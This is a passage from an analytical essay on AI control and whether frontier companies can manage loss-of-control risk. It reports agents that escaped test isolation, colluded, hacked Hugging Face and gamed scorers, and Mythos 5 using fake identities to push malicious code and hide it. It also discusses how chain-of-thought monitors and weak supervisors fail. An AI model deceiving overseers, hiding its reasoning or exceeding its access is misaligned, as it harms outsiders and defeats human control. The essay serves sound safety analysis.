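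Extra supervisors help only if they make different mistakes. If each one misses a tenth of harmful actions, three supervisors with unrelated mistakes would all miss the same action only one time in a thousand, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot would still miss one in ten. Frontier models learn from similar data by similar methods, so their blind spots may overlap a good deal. Supervising models might also cooperate with the systems they are supposed to watch.

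Russell called the idea of armed robots that protect people from other robots "frankly terrifying". LeCun answered that they would be more like police than an army, with authority only over machines. But people would still have to keep control of these robots. AI supervision could extend the reach of a small amount of trustworthy human judgement, but adding more layers won't produce a trustworthy supervisor if there isn't one to begin with.

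### Hinton's answer: make it care

Hinton thinks trying to keep superintelligence submissive is the wrong approach. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that such systems would be much smarter than us and would find ways around any restriction. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton would instead build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it cares about people even after it becomes more powerful than they are.

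Bostrom worries that an agent with bad goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. An agent with good goals has the same reason, which works in the proposal's favor. Hinton expects that most AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. If developers got the goals right once, the system would help protect those goals.

LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, since empathy could be one of the built-in limits. But he and Hinton disagree about who would be in charge. LeCun wants machines to be subservient to people, while Hinton has given up on that. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as saying "You can't fire your mother," and objects that the metaphor is sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine.

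A baby's power over its mother is also limited. It can wake her up, but she decides where they live and what it eats. Hinton describes something closer to being looked after than to being in control, and unlike childhood, it would be permanent. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton was framing the problem the wrong way, because nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it.

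Hinton would presumably answer that the alternatives are worse. In *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, an episode of the podcast One Decision, he said there was no chance of stopping AI development, so the only hope was to work out how to make a superintelligence benevolent. People who think governments could stop AI development have less reason to accept his bargain.

He admits he doesn't know how to build such an instinct. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years, during which a great many infants died, and some mothers still neglect their children. Developers would have to produce the instinct with their existing training methods, so their graders would need to distinguish a system that cares about people from one that has only learned to appear caring. If they got it wrong, the system's attachment to its goals would make the mistake harder to correct.

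## What tests and incidents show about control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into another company's servers and tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code, though nobody had told them to do either. Such incidents test parts of the control argument, though they can't settle whether a superintelligence would take over. They fairly strongly support the premise that training can leave a system with goals its developers don't want, and give some support to the premise that people will notice too late. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems would seek power on the scale of a takeover.

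### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to message one another, reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data and also copied some private test material to a public page. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms.

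Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents joined the messaging, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn about the automatic scorer, not to find an answer key, as early accounts such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* supposed. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

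This is close to what the control argument predicts when a system learns from imperfect grading. The agents pursued the score more than the skill it was supposed to measure, and they continued long after a sensible employee would have stopped and asked. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had reinforced it. The behaviour therefore appeared in training before it appeared in the test, though the company says only that this may have contributed to the attack.

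The incident is more ambiguous evidence of power-seeking. Some agents dropped their own tasks to collect credentials, access and information that might be useful to the group, roughly as instrumental convergence would predict. Others volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own task, and ended their runs early, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. OpenAI thinks the habit of unauthorised communication spread from training in which agents are allowed to work in teams. If so, training produced an unwanted tendency that nobody had rewarded directly, and that Russell's example of a coffee robot acting alone doesn't cover.

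The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had deliberately left internet access open, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations online. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

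In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent may have attacked because it thought everyone involved was part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this by recreating the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

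That casts serious doubt on the hope that a model which understands human morality will follow it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the testing conditions were unusual. UK AISI had misconfigured some runs so that the agent wrongly believed it had no legitimate way to succeed, and had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. But the agent also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

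Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, then connected it by mistake. Since the false information came from people, these cases are weaker evidence of bad goals than the UK one.

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during both tests and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The incidents from internal use matter most here because they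 make it harder to attribute all of this behavior to artificial test conditions.

### How long it took people to notice

| Case | Start | What brought it to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' forbidden messages | 12 May | A team saw some of the activity in late May, but its importance became clear only after a security alert on 19 July | About ten weeks |
| OpenAI agents inside Hugging Face | 11 July | The same alert; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Nine days |
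| Mythos 5 in the UK test | 25 July | A security alert about unusual data transfers on 28 July | Three days, then about an hour to contain |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 in a partner's test | January | Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's police tip | July | Anthropic's review | About two months to detect and report |

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents well before the attack. When their activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and let testing resume. The people in charge did not know that agents had been using the system to communicate, and by 8 July the agents were doing so again. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was safe, according to Fortune's *OpenAI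 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may slightly overstate how well the monitors would have worked, since OpenAI worked on its methods after learning what this attack looked like.

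These delays show that people can miss warning signs, but not that better-prepared people would have missed them. One team's observation failed to reach another, a monitor was off, and a test had the wrong settings, all of which a well-run organisation can fix. But the control argument is usually about a system clever enough to outwit its supervisors, and it is worrying that these agents got as far as they did without needing to be that clever. UK AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent a repeat.

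The table also includes only cases that became known. In early September, evidence emerged that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### Can a weak supervisor check a strong system?

People could understand what these agents had done once they looked. Control is harder when supervisors can't judge a system's work. Researchers simulate this by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one.

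Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known early experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a model about as capable as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, label a set of examples, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They wanted to know how much of GPT-4's extra ability would survive such a poor teacher, and measured it like this:

share of the gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

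The best possible score is GPT-4's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered close to 80% of the gap on language tasks with a training method that reinforced its own confident answers. Simple training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Predicting preferences is much closer to how companies train their models to behave well, so the 10% figure is more relevant.

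Even the high figure may not carry over to human supervision. A strong student model can learn to ignore a weak model's errors when they look like noise, but human errors are often systematic, and the student may learn to predict and reproduce them because doing so earns the reward.

Another approach is to have two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges were not allowed to read. AI judges who heard a debate were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% for those who heard nothing. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. This is encouraging, but the human judges could have understood the stories if they had read them, whereas people judging a superintelligence's research may not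 be able to understand it even with full access.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied a widening gap in ability between supervisors and the models they oversee. They used the chess rating scale to rate models at supervising and at deceiving supervisors. They then estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher, a gap that in chess gives the stronger player odds of about ten to one.

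| Task | Supervisor succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 52% |
| The party game Mafia, in which some players lie about their role | 14% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10% |
| A war game | 9% |

These results support the premise that checking gets harder as the gap grows, and suggest that it gets harder at very different rates for different kinds of work. But nobody knows what rating a superintelligence would have, and a party game is a crude model of running a laboratory. Checking for hidden faults in code had one of the lowest success rates, which is worrying because AI companies already leave most of their programming to AI.

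### Reading a model's reasoning

A weak supervisor does much better if it can read the stronger system's reasoning. Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o watch a more capable model, o3-mini, for cheating on programming tasks. o3-mini often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught about 95% of two common kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught about 60%.

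The researchers then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers who want the monitor to keep catching cheating therefore have to avoid penalising the model for its reasoning, even when they can see it planning something they dislike.

For a while, monitoring models' reasoning seemed to be working as a check. In late 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced a set of tests for it. Some of these changed a model's instructions and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning how the change had affected the answer. Most frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, and further training for reward had not made them noticeably harder to monitor, though the paper warned that this might not last. OpenAI's *Reasoning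 models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at shaping their reasoning on purpose and described this as reassuring.

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was less reassured, writing in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing" (Pachocki, 2026). One cause is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's published tests, reports that monitoring works substantially less well on the company's new GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

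Pachocki also writes that Astra is significantly better aligned than Sol. Both claims may be true, but if the first is true, the second is harder to verify, because reading models' reasoning is one of the main ways OpenAI learns how they behave. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's internal workings can make up for some of the loss. These monitors are still under development, and the company expects that how confident it can be in monitoring will increasingly limit progress.

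The summer's incidents exposed two further weaknesses. In the UK case, the reasoning was visible but misleading, because a monitor that reads "these people are simulated" may conclude that no harm is intended. In about 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators examined at OpenAI, agents had disguised one command as another to try to fool the automatic scorer. People would have relied on the same records.

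### Reasons for less concern

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, concluded that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control with no clear way back, but that they were improving in some of those abilities, including working autonomously. That judgement looks a little dated because it came five months before the Hugging Face attack. But the attack does not clearly show that it was wrong, since OpenAI shut the agents down soon after realising what they were doing.

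Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk. These views are consistent if most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet.

The harm so far has been small, less than ordinary criminals do every week. A maintainer wasted time, some private data leaked, and several companies had to clean up their systems. Small harm is weak evidence about how the agents would behave with more power, but decent evidence that they could not yet do much irreversible damage.

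The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI and UK AISI were testing hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that running the same test with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could cut the rate at which the model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Training for reward had not removed everything these models had learned from people about right and wrong.

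Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as its four. This is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but less so than the size of the search might imply, because most transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to do anything comparable. Claude also did the second stage of the search and may share blind spots with the system it was checking. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

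The agents were also pursuing tasks that people had given them, as OpenAI stresses in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), so it is misleading to call their behavior a rebellion. This offers limited reassurance, because the control argument doesn't depend on a rebellion. Russell's robot keeps people from switching it off only so that it can fetch the coffee it was told to fetch. The assigned tasks do show that the agents' known aims were narrow and mostly short-lived, and an agent whose aim is to pass a test would gain little from governing the world.

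Cotra is much more worried. She writes that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She cites the number of agents, how readily they cooperated and how ambitious their plans were. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, from which they could recruit later models. The trend she describes is real, but nobody has a way to measure progress towards takeover, and the remaining steps may be much harder than those already taken. She acknowledges that these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people.

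### From today's systems to superintelligence

The July 2026 case shows that AI systems can deceive people without being instructed to, but it doesn't show how often they do. Neither does the UK test, in which Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%) on one difficult and partly broken task. Its rate in ordinary use could be thousands of times lower.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests without a failure, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 clean tests, a failure rate of 0.1% is still possible, and over a million similar tasks that would mean about 1,000 failures. That would be tolerable for most software, but even one failure might be too many for a system that could take over.

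The calculation also relies on the unsafe assumptions that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell them apart. UK government testers found no confirmed sabotage when they gave four frontier models the chance to undermine safety research in a simulated laboratory, but the models could distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's experience with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, is another reason for doubt. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only during later internal use, after a 24-hour review.

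No current AI system has had a realistic opportunity to take permanent control, so nobody has seen whether one that behaves well now would still behave well if it expected a takeover to succeed.

Even a fall in the number of incidents could mean either that developers had fixed their training or that newer systems had become better at not getting caught. To tell which, developers would need an independent way to look for hidden goals, and they can test such methods on models in which they have planted one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in its grading and asked four teams who did not know this to investigate. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data, did not.

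## The case that companies can manage the risk

The simplest reason to leave managing the risk to the companies is that developers have the kind of access that the three successful teams had in Anthropic's experiment, and outsiders usually lack it. A developer can search the records of a model's work, rerun a suspicious episode thousands of times and retrain the model if something looks wrong. A regulator would first have to get access and then find staff who understood the records.

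The claim that developers can do most of the work of managing the risk, sooner and more competently than anyone else, is more defensible than the claim that their efforts are enough. Leading companies don't make the stronger claim. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI, conceded that no company could meet the challenge alone.

Developers can change their rules faster than legislators can. According to Anthropic (2026), language models did little more than chat when the company wrote its first safety framework in September 2023. By early 2026 they were browsing the web, running code and carrying out long tasks by themselves. A law written in 2023 that was as detailed as the framework would probably have regulated the wrong things. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote stricter rules for its training environments and began applying them within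 about a month.

Accidents are also bad for business. Customers may leave a company whose agents break into other people's servers, and victims can sue. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to compete over which took safety more seriously, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

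So far the commercial penalty looks limited. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic launched the largest initial public offering ever, raising over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A company also can't lose more than everything it has, so fear of bankruptcy deters it from risking an accident that kills a thousand people about as much as one that kills everyone.

A careful company at the frontier may also improve the behaviour of the others. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", and there is some evidence for it. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. Eleven other companies have now done so, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the idea. A company that had not competed, or had fallen far behind, would probably have had less influence.

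The last argument is that someone has to build defences. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a "defenders window", a limited time in which the best models can help people repair important systems before attackers have equally good ones. Jakub Pachocki considers the need for defensive systems the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument seems sound for ordinary hacking, where a flaw stays fixed once someone has repaired it. It is weaker for loss of control, because the new defensive system might itself escape.

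### From a threshold to a halt

Companies manage these risks mainly through safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023. Details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The company lists the dangers it considers catastrophic, such as help with making biological weapons. For each it sets a threshold, a level of ability at which its existing precautions would no longer be enough.
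2. Staff test new models for those abilities during development and before release.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, or the tests can't rule it out, the company adds stronger safeguards.
4. If the safeguards are inadequate, the company delays the release or stops developing the model.
5. Executives take these decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and in some companies a committee of the board can overrule them.

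OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the upper threshold to its Astra model, announcing that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, which is the ability to invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets after only a general instruction. The company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. About a month later it began releasing the model with a Critical rating.

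The framework affected what OpenAI did, and the company acted on preliminary evidence. But OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

Tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

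When the evidence is unclear, someone has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold that requires safeguards, and the company loses money if the answer is yes. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this a perverse incentive. The more expensive the required safeguards are, the more reason a company has not to admit that a model has reached the threshold.

Frameworks can also have exceptions for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It promised not to do so lightly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But if the rival's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI could keep that promise with weak safeguards of its own.

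### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A board committee is supposed to check executives who want to release a product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, partly because it promised to put safety decisions before financial ones. The agreement with California confirms that the committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it.

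The public doesn't know how the committee uses this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that it could ask for a delay until the company had dealt with a problem. He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Executives may fix problems before the committee has to object, or the committee may rarely object. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic but wanted to know whether the committee could hire its own staff. Without them, it would get nearly all its information from the people it oversees.

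The committee is only partly independent of the company. Sam Altman left it in 2024, but when O'Brien wrote, all its members except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. According to the Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment makes it harder to argue that the committee lacks expertise or doesn't take extinction seriously. But he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

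The appointment also limits what Christiano can do for the government. He remains an adviser to the federal body that tests frontier models, but has to stay out of all its model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. Few people have his experience, so a company that recruits one of them may weaken the outside checks on its work.

The bigger doubt is whether the committee can act early enough. Its best-known power is over releases, but a dangerous model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI never planned to release the internal research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a veto over releases would not have stopped the attack.

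OpenAI has since extended its rules to earlier stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

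OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed-off environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for everyday work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
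| External deployment | The public | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

In the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation because it says it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without internet access and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The internal safety group may review decisions at every stage, and the board committee oversees them. These measures answer much of the objection about timing, provided that the committee is as willing to stop an expensive training run as to delay a product, but there is no public example of it doing either.

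### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two voluntary pauses.

| Company | What it paused | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks; announced 18 August |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks; announced around the start of September |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
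| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Announced 30 November |

These pauses are the best evidence that companies will make real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great expense and delays to the company's research. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold after the two weeks ended, and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

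OpenAI also seems to have learned quickly. It took nine days to discover July's intrusion, but when an agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September, monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the work still took two and a half hours, which is why the company cares about the 35 seconds.

But three of the four pauses followed incidents, which is a dangerous way to learn if an incident could be irreversible. The companies also decided when it was safe to resume. During the September pause, OpenAI promised to restart only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed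 slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

The companies worry about what their rivals would do while they paused. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be difficult. By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, which suggests that even they doubt that pausing separately is enough.

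Anthropic's latest pause applies to the release of advanced AI models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's explanation that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse and gives the company time for more tests, but it does much less about a model that might escape during training or internal use.

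### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made both its pauses after dropping what many people had understood as a promise to pause. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026.

The company gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the company would eventually need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. Its example was the highest security standard proposed by the research organisation RAND, which should stop even the most capable state hackers. RAND considers meeting that standard currently impossible, and thinks a company would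 probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on the argument that if Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted in Futurism, "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training." Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulators.

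Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, admits in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding. Anthropic benefited from that impression and, as Williams and Freund point out, did not correct it.

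Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also promised to try to match any rival's better safeguards if the cost was comparable. It made protection against theft by states a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. Outside experts review the reports only in narrow circumstances.

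Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to play down the danger. A company that openly reports an unacceptable risk and continues anyway at least gives the public accurate information. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

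The later pauses support both sides. Anthropic stopped some work when no rule required it to, so dropping the promise did not mean it would never slow down. But nobody outside the company could have predicted when it would stop or for how long, and a rival deciding whether to slow down as well needs to know that in advance. The policy is also easy to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between February and July.

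### Resignations and a public accusation

Some of the strongest criticism has come from people who worked on these systems. Jacob Coxon explained why he thought the companies kept racing in the posts announcing his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build advanced AI first.

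Coxon offered little evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon didn't name any project that someone should stop or any warning that managers had ignored. TechSpot (2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic only in July, after three years at OpenAI. But he gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before they would have become very valuable. His account of Anthropic's motives also doesn't depend on leaked documents, because it closely resembles the reasoning the company had published in February.

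Anthropic's leaders responded differently. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon but added that the company was trying its best. Amodei suggested in an interview with Anderson Cooper that Coxon had not mainly been talking about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that almost immediately, according to Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). Robinson's departure is in one respect harder to dismiss than Coxon's, because self-management depends on honest internal reporting and he had been in charge of some of it.

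On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A few weeks earlier, Christiano had done the opposite of what Bengio recommends. Careful employees can find faults and argue for delays, but their presence also makes a company look safer than it may be. If they all left, the companies would lose the people most likely to object. Staying therefore makes sense mainly for people who have some power to change decisions and would resign publicly if they found they had none.

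The broadest attack on Anthropic came on 18 November, the day before its share sale. Center for AI Safety's statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, but also Beff Jezos, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. People who want development to speed up and people who want it to stop can both object to Anthropic's reputation for safety, so the signatures are little evidence of what the company should do instead.

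Anthropic may well be both safer than its rivals and not safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits the company with some good decisions that required sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, but he considers that culture still inadequate. Soares accepts that it may be hard to know what is right in a race nobody can stop alone. But he argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence for that reason has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances.

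### What a company can do by itself

A company can do most about dangers that begin in its own systems and that it can afford to reduce. It can keep its agents off the internet, read their reasoning, hold back a model that helps people make weapons, and make sure one team's warning reaches the others. Anthropic found that it could afford its stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons without waiting for anyone else to act. Most of the failures behind the summer's incidents were also of this kind, and OpenAI fixed several of them within months.

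No company can reliably prevent theft by a hostile state, even if all its rivals are equally careful, because the defences would probably require a government's help.

How fast a company develops AI depends heavily on its rivals. It can stop for two weeks and catch up later, but if it paused for a year it might lose its customers, its best researchers and its influence over everyone else. If solving alignment takes years, the short pauses of 2026 are a poor guide to what companies would do. Safeguards can also put a company at a disadvantage. A company that spends an extra 20% on monitoring has less left for research than one that doesn't, and the difference may grow as models become harder to monitor.

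Even if a company makes its own systems safe, the danger from other companies' systems remains. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing an AI takeover. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. If one of them eliminates its own risk, the total falls only to 7.8%.

Anthropic says it stays in the race because the other companies would be more dangerous without it. In this example, if one company dropped out, the world would be worse off only if the risk at each of the remaining four rose from 2% to more than about 2.5%. That could happen, because the others would lose a leading company's methods and example, but it might not, because they would also be under less pressure to hurry. Nobody has measured either effect, and each company that makes this argument has a large financial stake in the answer.

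## The case that governments must intervene

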